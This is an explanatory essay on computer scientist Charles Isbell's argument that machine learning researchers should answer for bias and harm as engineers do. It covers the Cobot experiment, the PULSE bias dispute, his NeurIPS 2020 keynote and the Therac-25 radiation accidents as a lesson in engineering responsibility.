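# Charles Isbell on bias, accountability and machine learning as engineering

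## Isbell's career and view of machine learning as computing

Charles Isbell is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive rules from examples. Isbell has also been chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since August 2025. In *You Can't Escape Hyperparameters and Latent Variables*, the opening keynote at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020, Isbell argued that researchers must take responsibility for harm done by systems built on their work, as engineers in older fields already must. The argument starts from a view of what machine learning is, and the kind of research Isbell did helped greatly to shape that view.

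Isbell earned a bachelor's degree at Georgia Tech in 1990 and a doctorate at MIT in 1998, with a thesis on text retrieval. He spent four years at AT&T Labs, then joined Georgia Tech in 2002 and was dean of its College of Computing from 2019 to 2023. He was provost, the chief academic officer, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison from 2023 to 2025, before the University of Illinois Board of Trustees (2025) appointed him chancellor. Much of his career went into teaching. At Georgia Tech he helped design Threads, a new structure for the computing curriculum, and an online master's degree in computer science that had about 12,000 students, according to a curriculum vitae from his Wisconsin years. In that document he describes himself first as a "computationalist", ahead of "researcher" and "educator".

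### Interactive AI

Isbell calls the research programme "interactive AI". An agent is a program that chooses its own actions. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Isbell (2018) described the aim as making agents that can coexist with many others, including people. Georgia Tech's *The Laboratory for Interactive Artificial Intelligence* states more bluntly that humans "are not only in the loop, they are the loop".

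Isbell gave the reasons for working this way in *Charles Isbell*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from November 2020. He argued that intelligence in isolation is close to meaningless, because people are intelligent together and learn faster by borrowing what others already know. A program that has learned one person's habits must also adapt when those habits change, and when it meets another person who wants something else. Isbell complained that most machine learning researchers over-engineer a solution to one task and then move on. He thought they would do better to leave a system running for months in a messy environment that they cannot control.

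Isbell had done that twenty years earlier with Cobot. The program took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users move between rooms and chat. Its makers wanted it to become "an actual part of that community" (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). In May 2000 they added reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game known as a roll call, or keeping quiet. Anyone present could reward or punish the choice with a typed command. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported in *Cobot* that over five months the program took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

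Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues found two likely causes. Users got bored with things they had liked at first, and users who were getting what they wanted stopped giving feedback. The most active trainer, "User M", loved roll calls. Cobot's model of M's tastes ended up giving roll calls a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.11 for each action in a model with no preferences, yet M gave less feedback as the match improved. Judged by average reward alone, the experiment would have looked like a failure. The extent of its success is still open to question, because 218 of the 254 users gave feedback twenty times or fewer, and the program detected no strong preference for most users.

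The team also had to decide whose wishes would count. They correctly expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training (M alone gave nearly a fifth of all the feedback), so they gave each user a separate model. Cobot acted on a mixture of the models of whoever was in the room, which limited what any one person could impose on the rest. The team also had technical reasons, since separate models learn faster from scarce data. The stakes in a chat room were low, but they still had to make a decision about fairness between people to get a working program. In this sense, interactive AI makes effects on people part of the technical problem.

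### Basic terms

In machine learning, a computer fits a rule, called a model, to past examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. The fitting is called training. Courts or parole boards use statistical risk assessment tools to predict whether a person will offend again. Such a tool might turn age, work history and past convictions into a score from 1 to 10.

Developers need past cases with known outcomes to train such a tool. Nobody has a record of every crime, so they may use rearrest instead. Rearrest is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one people care about. The files will also have gaps. For example, having a family to go home to may well affect what happens to a prisoner after release. If the files don't record this, it is a latent variable, which means it influences the data but isn't in it.

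A loss function scores a model's errors, and training adjusts the model to reduce that score. Suppose three people took 1, 2 and 9 months to find work after release, and a model must predict a single number for everybody. With the same data, the best prediction is the mean, 4 months, if the loss is the square of each error, but the median, 2 months, if the loss is each error's size, without squaring.

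A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training. For example, *k*-nearest neighbours assigns a new case the most common class among the *k* most similar old cases, and somebody has to choose *k*. Isbell extends the term to every design decision around the problem, which would include the decision to use rearrest.

"Bias" has several technical meanings that have little to do with each other. In Isbell's argument it means systematic errors or outcomes that unfairly disadvantage a group of people, as when a tool wrongly rates the residents of one district as dangerous more often than those of another. Statistical bias is any consistent error in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense but treats nobody unfairly. A bias feature is a constant input to a model. Each user's model in Cobot had one, always set to 1, whose weights captured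 what the user liked regardless of what else was happening in the room.

Inductive bias, which is different again, is the set of assumptions that lead a learning method to choose one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. For example, the line *y* = *x* passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so does the curve *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). At *x* = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. Nothing in the three points favours either answer, so a method needs a further assumption to make any prediction. A learning system therefore cannot be free of bias in every sense of the word.

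The remaining terms concern the people around a model. A systems approach means treating the model's users, its setting, the people it affects and its possible misuse as part of the design. Designers would ask, for example, what a tired judge will do with a score of 7. Transparency means letting people inspect a system's data and decisions, and giving a reason for each output. A prisoner could then find out that two missed appointments had raised the score. Accountability means that identifiable people must answer for what the system does and face consequences. A supplier that loses its contract over a faulty score is accountable, even if outsiders cannot inspect the score.

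### Machine learning and statistics

Isbell's first premise is that machine learning is more than computational statistics, or statistics done at scale by computer. Isbell defended this in December 2020 on *Charles Isbell and Michael Littman*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, against Littman, a Brown University computer scientist, close friend and former AT&T colleague. Much of the exchange is banter, but Isbell argued that it is useful to think of a lot of what machine learning is, "or certainly should be", as software engineering and as programming languages. Isbell was partly describing the field and partly, with the words "should be", calling for it to change.

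Isbell's main reason was that so much depends on decisions made around the problem, such as which metric and loss function to use. In the November episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Isbell had said that one of the big holes in the field is that researchers get caught up in the deep network (the many-layered kind of model behind most recent progress) and forget that they are working from "a set of parameters that we made up". Slightly different parameters could have led to completely different outcomes. Isbell thought that training in computing should guard against this, because writing a program forces people to make their assumptions explicit.

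This view rests on a more general idea that models, languages and machines are equivalent in computing. Isbell's example was regular expressions and finite automata. A regular expression is a compact notation for a pattern of text. For instance, *ab\** describes an *a* followed by any number of *b*s. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a text one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it. Every regular expression has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the texts it matches, and every finite automaton has a corresponding regular expression. So a description can also be something that runs. Programmers have to remember that somebody will eventually run their models, while mathematicians may be content with models that are true on paper.

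Isbell's next reason was debugging. According to Isbell, someone who takes the statistical view worries about the equation, while someone who takes the computing view asks what it means to program, develop and build the system, and so what it means to debug it. Isbell left that last question open. It is hard because a learned system can misbehave even when every line of code is correct. The programmer of a payroll system can compare what it does with what it should do and look for the faulty line, but in a learned system the fault may be in the data, the label or the loss function. With Cobot, the falling average looked like a bug in the learning, but the fault turned out to be in how the learning was measured.

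Isbell also compared machine learning to chemistry. Chemistry is "just physics", Isbell said, but it is more useful to think about it as chemistry because the level of abstraction matters. Isbell thought the same of game theory, which one could restate as statistics without gaining much. If machine learning relates to statistics as chemistry relates to physics, then it does reduce to statistics in principle, and the claim is only that the higher-level description is more useful. That claim is reasonable, but it needs examples of things people notice under one description and miss under the other.

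Isbell said that around 2000, ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, drew largely the same people but had different audiences in mind. ICML was machine learning done by computer scientists, while NeurIPS was machine learning done by computer scientists "trying to impress statisticians". He thought this difference changed what they chose to worry about. His account is anecdotal, and Littman remembered the contrast differently, with ICML as the computer science conference and NeurIPS as more of an engineering one.

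Littman replied that Isbell had "a narrow view of statistics". Isbell had said that machine learning is also about rules and symbols, but Littman pointed out that ordinary statisticians sometimes work on rules too, when they test them against data. Littman also recalled an early mentor, Tom Landauer, who taught that statistics is how you keep from lying to yourself. Isbell accepted that. In chemistry it sometimes helps to remember the physics, and Littman wanted to "befriend statistics" for the same reason.

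Littman has a point, and it applies to Isbell's own examples. Statisticians have a theory of how the best estimate depends on the loss function, so the idea isn't a discovery of software engineers. The Cobot team also used a sensible statistical analysis to get past their misleading average, comparing the actions each user had rewarded with the actions the program took when that user was in the room. But the theory takes the loss as given. It shows that squared error leads to the mean and absolute error to the median, but it doesn't determine which of those a parole board should want. Somebody has to decide that, and Isbell's case is strongest when it is limited to such decisions.

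By the end, Isbell and Littman disagreed about little. Both think machine learning is more than statistics and that statistics matters to it. Littman said that practitioners of the two fields worry about different things and in different ways, which Isbell accepted as the least one could say. Isbell added that statisticians better understand the formal mathematics and what a number ultimately means, and that computational statistics is "a means to an end". Isbell's curriculum vitae lists an article on the software engineering of machine learning systems that the two published with Peter Norvig in February 2023.

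### The course assignment

Isbell and Littman have taught machine learning together to at least 10,000 people, by Isbell's estimate. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Isbell used the first assignment to illustrate the computing view. Students must implement five standard methods: *k*-nearest neighbours, support vector machines, boosting, decision trees and neural networks. By "implement", Isbell explained, "I mean steal the code". Students must also find two interesting datasets, run all five methods on them, justify the choice and analyse the results. They earn their marks for this work and get none for making the code run.

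A dataset is "interesting" here if it reveals differences between the methods, and two datasets are interesting as a pair if they reveal different ones. If most of the columns in a table are irrelevant to the answer, they can make *k*-nearest neighbours inaccurate, because it measures similarity across all of them, while a decision tree can often leave them out. On a second table, where every column carries a little information, *k*-nearest neighbours might well do better than the tree. A student who has found such a pair has learned something about the inductive bias of both methods that implementing them from scratch would not necessarily have taught.

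Students often object that the only way to understand an algorithm is to code it. Isbell called this "a very programmer, software engineering view of the world" and thinks it is wrong, though writing the code does force people to wrestle with the method. This seems to conflict with his wish that researchers would see their work as software engineering. The best explanation is that he uses the phrase both for writing code and for deciding what a system is for and checking whether it does that, and recommends only the second. Kästner and Kang (2020), in *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems*, used the term more literally. They designed a course at Carnegie Mellon to teach students who already knew machine learning the engineering skills that ordinary courses leave out when they cover modelling "under artificial conditions". A student who had done only Isbell's assignment would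 still need a course like theirs to learn how to keep a large system running.

Isbell replies to the students that machine learning differs from sorting, where an algorithm works or fails whatever the numbers stand for. In machine learning the data matter "more than almost anything", and a student who is busy fixing a division by zero is not looking at them. Isbell says students come to love the assignment, though only at the end, and neither teacher offered any measure of what they learn from it. He wants them to get into the habit of asking which question they are actually answering with the data, as opposed to the one they thought they were asking. Developers who train a risk assessment tool on rearrests face the same problem, because they want to predict who will offend again but can use their data only to predict whom the police will arrest.

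## How bias enters through design choices as well as data

In his NeurIPS keynote, Isbell rejected the "myth" that bias is "only due to biased datasets" and so no concern of individual scientists, according to *Our top takeaways from NeurIPS 2020 on Responsible Machine Learning*, a blog post by the company Arthur. This claim would give developers who train a risk assessment tool on rearrests an excuse if the tool is unfair, since they could say that the police produced the data and they only fitted a model. Researchers had argued about the claim in public six months before the keynote.

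### The PULSE dispute

PULSE is a program that makes a sharp picture of a face from a pixelated one. Sachit Menon, Alexandru Damian and colleagues at Duke University introduced it in *PULSE* (2020). On 20 June 2020 a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. An engineer then tried photographs of Kamala Harris, Lucy Liu and others with similar results, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*.

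Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Duke team also blamed the data. Synced (2020) reported that the team added a warning about StyleGAN to their paper. StyleGAN, the ready-made face generator inside PULSE, produces white faces much more often than faces of people of colour. The team cited a study of artificially generated faces in which 72.6% were white, 13.8% Asian and 10.1% Black.

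Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial she had helped give at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. The organisers had called the tutorial "required viewing for us all", according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*.

LeCun then explained that he had never said bias came "only" from data. In tweets that The Gradient, an online magazine, collected, he listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (what training tries to optimise) and how people deploy the system. He claimed more narrowly that data had become the primary source. Older systems relied on features that people designed by hand, whereas deep networks learn their own from raw inputs. He argued that choosing one kind of network over another would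 not bias a system against people of a certain type. He thought the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category appears during training.

Isbell joined the discussion on 22 June. He wrote that it confused him, since surely everyone knew that learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond the biases in data, to say nothing of complicated systems with many steps, parameters and loss functions. LeCun answered this line of criticism by saying that he had not been talking about inductive bias. The distinction was fair, because an inductive bias need not disadvantage anybody. But a preference for straight lines over curves, for example, can do so when a curve fits one group of people better than another.

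In his other two tweets, which don't depend on the double meaning, Isbell complained that LeCun's framing frees an algorithm's designer from having to think about its hidden assumptions, making it harder for engineers who use the algorithm to understand the effects of later decisions. He also granted that networks which learn their own features might reduce the designer's bias. But then, he argued, the only way left to put knowledge about the world into the system is to find perfect data, and he asked whether that was "an optimal, *ahem*, design choice".

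Some of the arguments on Isbell's side were weaker. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, for example, wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white with a squared loss, while more people might look Black with an absolute loss. The choice of loss does matter, but in the simplest case it has the opposite effect. If seven people have a skin tone of 0 on some scale and three have a tone of 10, the mean, 3, minimises the squared loss, and the median, 0, which ignores the minority, minimises the absolute loss.

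The way PULSE works suggests that LeCun was right about the immediate cause but that his explanation was incomplete. PULSE searches for a new face instead of sharpening the pixelated picture. According to The Batch, StyleGAN generates a face from a list of numbers, and PULSE shrinks that face to the size of the pixelated picture, compares the two, adjusts the numbers and repeats the process 100 times. Many different faces shrink to nearly the same few pixels, so the pixelated picture isn't enough to determine which one is correct. PULSE's designers chose to use a generator that favours white faces, to accept any face that shrinks correctly, and to show one face when they could have shown ten. More varied data would have changed which face came out, but PULSE would still have picked one of many possible faces.

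### The keynote

Isbell gave the keynote on 7 December 2020 at NeurIPS, which was online that year because of the pandemic and had more than 20,000 participants. He used the online format to make a 45-minute film based on *A Christmas Carol*. AIhub's *#NeurIPS2020 invited talks round-up* (2020) describes Littman's Scrooge as "a blinkered machine learning theorist". Georgia Tech's *Isbell to Present Keynote at Premier Neural Processing Conference* had announced that Isbell would play the Ghosts of AI Past, Present and Future. In AIhub's account, the ghosts were interviews with many researchers on topics including how to make systems more robust.

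Isbell wrote in the abstract that these researchers came from machine learning, theory, computer perception and education. McCarty (2021), a humanities scholar at King's College London, recalled in *learning about machine learning* that one of them stressed the importance of having "the right people in the room" when important decisions are made. McCarty gave the example of designing software that recommends whether to extend a prison sentence.

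In the abstract, Isbell also gave researchers a scientific reason to take responsibility, promising to explore "scientifically interesting problems" that appear once they move from narrow algorithms to complete systems. Casting a friend as Scrooge also let him include a sceptic's objections, though a character in a recorded film is easier to argue against than LeCun.

AIhub reported "rave reviews" of the talk in the live chat and on social media. Kahn (2020), in *A.I. needs to get real*, a Fortune newsletter, called it a "tour-de-force" and noticed that many of the other invited speakers took up the theme of making sure that AI does good, or at least no harm. *Some brief notes on NeurIPS 2020*, an attendee's account, described it as "more like a small film" than a talk, "but also quite important". McCarty wanted a book, because people need an argument like this in writing to examine it closely.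 Much of the praise was for the film-making, and the praise is weak evidence that anyone who had agreed with LeCun in June changed their mind.

### Other people's business

Besides blaming the data, researchers can say that the effects of their work belong to another field. In Kahn's summary, Isbell argued that they should stop "ducking responsibility" by leaving such questions to data science, anthropology or political science. He wanted them to ask, when they first sit down to create an algorithm, who will use the system, on whom, and what could go wrong. The excuse has some merit, since few machine learning theorists know much about prisons. But Isbell didn't expect them to work everything out alone and, by Kahn's account, wanted them to collaborate far more with the other people who have a stake in the system.

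The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave an example in The Batch of why the questions have to come early. Suppose a team uses unbiased data to build a system that helps payday lenders set interest rates without discriminating. In California, a lender can charge 459% interest on a 14-day loan of $100, and Black Americans use such loans disproportionately. Ng concluded that even a fair algorithm would especially hurt them. Changing the dataset or the loss function wouldn't help, because the harm comes from the decision to build the system.

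Isbell made a related point when he discussed the keynote on the podcast TWIML AI. According to the show notes, he and the host explored how researchers should stop thinking of themselves as "compiler hackers" and begin to see possibilities that the field has ignored. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can carry out, and the people who build one don't need to know whether it will translate a game or hospital software. Isbell probably meant that machine learning researchers think of their methods the same way, as general tools whose uses are up to somebody else.

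The comparison is unfair to compiler hackers in one respect. They can use the programming language's definition to check that a compiled program does what its source code specifies. When the data leave the answer open, as in PULSE, the designers of a learning method have no such definition to consult. They rely on their own assumptions instead, so they have less of an excuse than compiler hackers do.

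Stinson (2025), in the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, uses alphabetical order to test the defence that algorithms are neutral because they are mathematics. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, and then were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The surnames were accurate, so the choice to use alphabetical order, rather than an error in the data, determined which pupils waited.

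Stinson also once supervised an exam for the students in a large mathematics course whose names began with Z. All but one of the roughly 80 students in the hall were Asian, but the hall was as good as the others, so the sorting hurt nobody. Stinson defines an algorithm as a set of rules for a particular task, which means the same rules can be fair for one task and discriminatory for another. This is Stinson's reply to the possible objection that the fault in Toronto lay in the hiring rather than the alphabetical sorting. The dispute is partly about what "algorithm" means, but Isbell's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because on either definition a person chose the rule and could have chosen a different one.

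### An illustration with two models

A choice of metric can create a disadvantage even when the data stay the same, as this invented example shows. In a dataset, 90% of the people belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2. Developers have trained two models on the dataset and must pick one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in group 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Errors in group 2 | 30% | 14% |
| Average over all people | 6.6% | 6.8% |
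| Average with the groups weighted equally | 17% | 10% |

Most developers would look at the average over all people and pick A, which makes 66 mistakes among 1,000 people, compared with 68 for B. But 30 of A's mistakes fall on the 100 people in group 2, compared with 14 of B's. If developers give group 2's error rate a weight of *w* and the other group's a weight of 1 − *w*, the weighted error rate is 4 + 26*w* percent for A and 6 + 8*w* percent for B, so B has the lower rate whenever *w* is greater than one ninth. Averaging over all people sets *w* at one tenth, just below that point.

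A is defensible because it counts everyone once and makes fewer mistakes. Weighting the groups equally treats a mistake in group 2 as nine times as serious as one in group 1, which some people will think unfair. Nothing in the data shows which view is right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) names two of the ways such a choice does harm. "Learning bias" arises when the training objective suits some groups less well than others. "Evaluation bias" arises when a benchmark or metric doesn't represent the people the system is meant for. Choosing A for its average could be evaluation bias even if nothing went wrong in training.

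LeCun might reply that the 90/10 split is itself a data problem, and he would be right if the tool will serve a population that is half group 2, because the sample would then be wrong. If the population is 90/10, the sample is accurate, and rebalancing it to 50/50 makes it less accurate. At the error rates in the table, the ordinary average on a rebalanced test set is the same as the equally weighted average, 17% against 10%. Rebalancing is therefore another way of giving group 2 more weight. Alex Rubinsteyn made this point to LeCun in June, when he called equalising the categories "also an algorithmic choice".

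Collecting more examples from group 2 could reduce the errors of both models, and may well be the best option. Developers would still have to choose between the improved models and decide how large a gap they can accept.

This is consistent with Isbell's remark on the Lex Fridman Podcast that data matter "more than almost anything". He immediately added "not everything", and he advised students to live with the data and not get distracted by the algorithm. A student who did that here would notice that one person in ten belongs to group 2 and ask how the results for that group differ from the average. A team that agrees with LeCun that most of its trouble comes from the data is still responsible for how it uses the data.

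### Experiments on design choices

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) comes closest to directly testing whether real models differ in this way, which invented figures can't show. Its experiments used "perfect" data, in which every group was equally common and group membership was unrelated to the correct answer. Performance gaps between groups remained, and their size varied from model to model.

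One experiment compared how well models performed for people at different income levels. Some groups may be harder for any model to get right, so the researchers also trained models on one group at a time to see what gap to expect. The gap was wider when a model was trained on everybody, and that model did worse than expected on the poorest quarter. This refutes the claim that bias comes only from unbalanced data. It doesn't refute LeCun's claim that data are the primary source of bias, because the experiment removed the imbalance and didn't measure how much harm the imbalance would have done.

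*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) suggests how a training method can make bias worse. It studies gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model step by step to reduce its loss. When training data are scarce, gradient descent can give too much importance to features that predict the answer only moderately well. The model then predicts the common answer even more often than it occurs. By selecting features more carefully, the researchers reduced this effect without losing accuracy, and in some cases removed it. The bias they measured was how often a model over-predicts a class, which needn't harm anyone. It would cause harm if the class were "will offend again" and the weak features were more common in one district. The effect also requires both scarce data and a particular method, so it is hard to say which is to blame.

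Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, has argued for several years that bias is more than a data problem. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, draws on her work to argue that design choices meant to maximise accuracy on a test set often sacrifice fairness. One reason is that models learn difficult and underrepresented features late in training, so developers who stop early because average performance has levelled off may stop before the model has learned what it needs for a minority. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, also influences what a model learns. Training length and learning rate are both hyperparameters in the ordinary, narrow sense, and most developers would regard them as purely technical.

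Hyperparameters can also determine which method appears best. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, which cites Isbell's keynote, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known comparison of training methods on a standard set of small images. When they tuned only the learning rate, a popular method called Adam did worse than two simpler ones. When they also tuned a second Adam setting, the difference disappeared. The images and the network were the same both times. Tests of statistical significance did not reveal the problem, because each result looked sound by itself.

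They proposed that researchers draw a conclusion only if it holds up when many runs are repeatedly resampled. With 200 runs for each method, the simplest method failed to beat Adam in 78.8% of the resamples. A researcher who required 75% agreement would conclude that it was no better than Adam, but one who required 80% would not draw a conclusion.

The experiment is relevant to the choice between A and B, although it didn't involve groups of people. The two models differ by only 0.2 percentage points on the usual average, and a slightly different hyperparameter search could easily reverse a lead that small. The error rate for group 2 might then be 30% or 14%, depending on which settings somebody tried.

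Cooper and colleagues used modal logic, the logic of what is possible and necessary, which computer scientists already use to prove things about programs. They chose it over statistics because nobody picks the range of settings at random, so there is no probability distribution to reason from. Their use of modal logic is a better example of what the computing view adds than any that Isbell gave Littman.

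## What it would mean for researchers to answer for harm as engineers do

In the abstract of the NeurIPS keynote, Isbell wrote that every successful technological field reaches a moment when people start to use its products everywhere "and, inevitably, something goes wrong". Isbell's examples were a badly designed interface that leads to an aircraft disaster and a "buggy controller" that gives a cancer patient a lethal dose of radiation. The field must then "choose to mature" and take responsibility for avoiding such harm. Isbell thought machine learning had reached that moment.

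The abstract doesn't name the controller, but the description fits the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Their account shows what maturing involved in this case and who brought it about.

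### The Therac-25 accidents

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold eleven Therac-25 machines to clinics in the United States and Canada. The machine could treat a tumour with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a target and then passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at a dangerous concentration.

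In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and corrected it within a few seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and because of a programming error it detected corrections only early in that period. One part of the program therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low. The manual did not explain the message, and the machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient, already hurt, was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. He died five months later. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000.

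AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. According to the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, they said they knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer. The clinic put the machine back into use, and four days later the same operator made another quick correction and got the same message. Her patient died within three weeks. Hager and the operator then worked until they could produce the fault at will, which took practice because the fault depended on typing speed.

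An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error but did not injure anyone because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from coming on. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started to use it, because beginners made so many odd corrections. AECL left some of these hardware safeguards, known as interlocks, out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

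The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment. The patient, who needed 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

The organisation had failed as well. One person wrote the software over several years and left little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without explaining the figure. After the Ontario accident, the company blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. This claim helped persuade staff at Yakima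 that the machine could not have caused an earlier patient's unexplained burns.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan to correct it, which AECL revised five times. The final version added a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single abnormal pulse, an independent monitor for the turntable, and error messages that operators could understand. The clinics formed a user group and pressed for further hardware changes. In 1990 Congress required health-care facilities to report such incidents, which previously only manufacturers and importers had to do.

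"Choose to mature" makes this sound more voluntary than it was. AECL changed its machine because injured patients sued, physicists investigated and regulators kept rejecting its plans. The programmer never had to answer for the harm. He left the company in 1986, and lawyers in one of the lawsuits could not find out what training he had. If this case is a guide, a field takes responsibility when outsiders can force its organisations to do so.

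Some of the lessons did not last, either. Thirty years later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that radiation overdoses were still happening and that the FDA's follow-through had been weak. Machine learning researchers who want to copy a mature field should copy its best practice, which may differ considerably from its ordinary practice.

### Practices that machine learning could borrow

According to Leveson, nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. Programming errors like those in the Therac-25 are rarely the cause. The buggy controller is therefore an unusual example, but Leveson's point helps Isbell's argument, because using rearrest as a proxy label for reoffending in a risk assessment tool is a flawed requirement of this kind.

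Engineers look for such errors with a hazard analysis, which starts from a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. For a parole tool, one harm would be that the board keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The police may patrol that person's district heavily, so its residents' rearrest rates overstate how often they offend. A clerk may have merged the records of two people with the same name, or a board member may treat a score of 7 as a verdict. Each cause needs a different remedy, and retraining the model would address only some of them.

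The designers could also look for an equivalent of the missing interlock. For example, they could prevent the board from counting a high score against a prisoner until it had heard the prisoner's reply. Such a safeguard can work even if nobody has found the error in the score. Leveson and Turner report that an FDA official who reviewed the repaired Therac-25 could not be certain that all the software problems were gone, but was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe.

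Researchers have to test a system where people will use it. Some of the Therac-25's software came from earlier machines, and Leveson and Turner warned against assuming that long use makes software safe. They wrote that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used". A parole tool that worked well in one state would need new tests in another, where the police, the records and the board members are different.

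Leveson also distrusts calculated probabilities of failure, because they leave out whatever is hard to quantify. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The programme had not lost a submarine in the 54 years since 1963; before that, the Navy had lost one every three years on average. Machine learning researchers could reply that they measure error rates on real cases rather than guessing them as AECL did. That is fair if they use those rates only for the population they tested, but applying them to another state would also be guessing.

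Incident reporting would be the hardest practice to transfer. A radiation burn appears within days or weeks, but a prisoner wrongly denied parole gets no chance to prove the board wrong. Reporting was poor even for physical injuries. A government study that Leveson and Turner cite found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. A parole board would have to compare outcomes between groups regularly, because it could not rely on the people harmed to notice and complain.

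### Licences and codes of ethics

The subtitle of the keynote is *Machine Learning as a Software Engineering Enterprise*, which suggests that software engineers already take the responsibility that researchers avoid. But Isbell was harsher about computing as a whole in written testimony to a US House subcommittee while he was dean at Georgia Tech. He wrote that the field had long been an "intellectual Wild West" and that its members, unlike engineers, lawyers or medical professionals, had not "built responsibility for our actions into the structure of our field". He wanted computer scientists to accept responsibility for how people use and even abuse their products, which he considered broader than ethics, bias or privacy.

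Software engineering is part of computing, so the testimony raises a problem for the keynote. If software engineers have no such structure either, researchers can't get one by imitating them. In 1993 Leveson and Turner expected this to change, writing that more events like the Therac-25 accidents would make certification of software engineers "inevitable".

The National Society of Professional Engineers campaigned to license software engineers whose work affects public safety, such as those who build systems for emergency dispatch or power grids. NCEES, the council that sets the US engineering licensing exams, first offered one in software engineering in 2013. It held the exam five times, for a total of 81 candidates, and decided to drop it after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many competent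 software engineers had no preparation. Software engineers also had little reason to take the exams, since few programming jobs require a licence.

The best-known code of ethics in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which was revised in 2018. Under the code, computing professionals should avoid harm and thoroughly evaluate the risks of their systems, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning. The ACM can expel a member who violates the code, but people can write software or publish research without being members. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions by giving 168 students and professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling people to consider the code made no observable difference to their answers. The experiment measured responses to short written scenarios, so a code might still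 help in a workplace that enforces it.

Researchers still have an example to copy. The FDA could act against the Therac-25 although its programmer had no licence, because the law regulated the machine and its manufacturer. Legislators could likewise attach duties to any tool that a parole board uses, whoever wrote it. Isbell did not ask Congress to license researchers, and licensing would suit them badly. The physicist who published the equations behind a bridge does not answer for it as the engineer who approved it does. A researcher may resemble either one, depending on how close the work is to a particular use.

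### Foresight, many hands and the deployer

A researcher who works on general methods can object that nobody could foresee all their uses. Someone who finds a slightly faster way to train neural networks, for example, could list every industry that might use it, but the list wouldn't help anyone. NeurIPS faced this problem in 2020, when it asked authors to describe the possible misuses of their work and the consequences of failure. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) argued in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* that a key challenge for authors is "failures of imagination", a phrase they took from Arthur C. Clarke.

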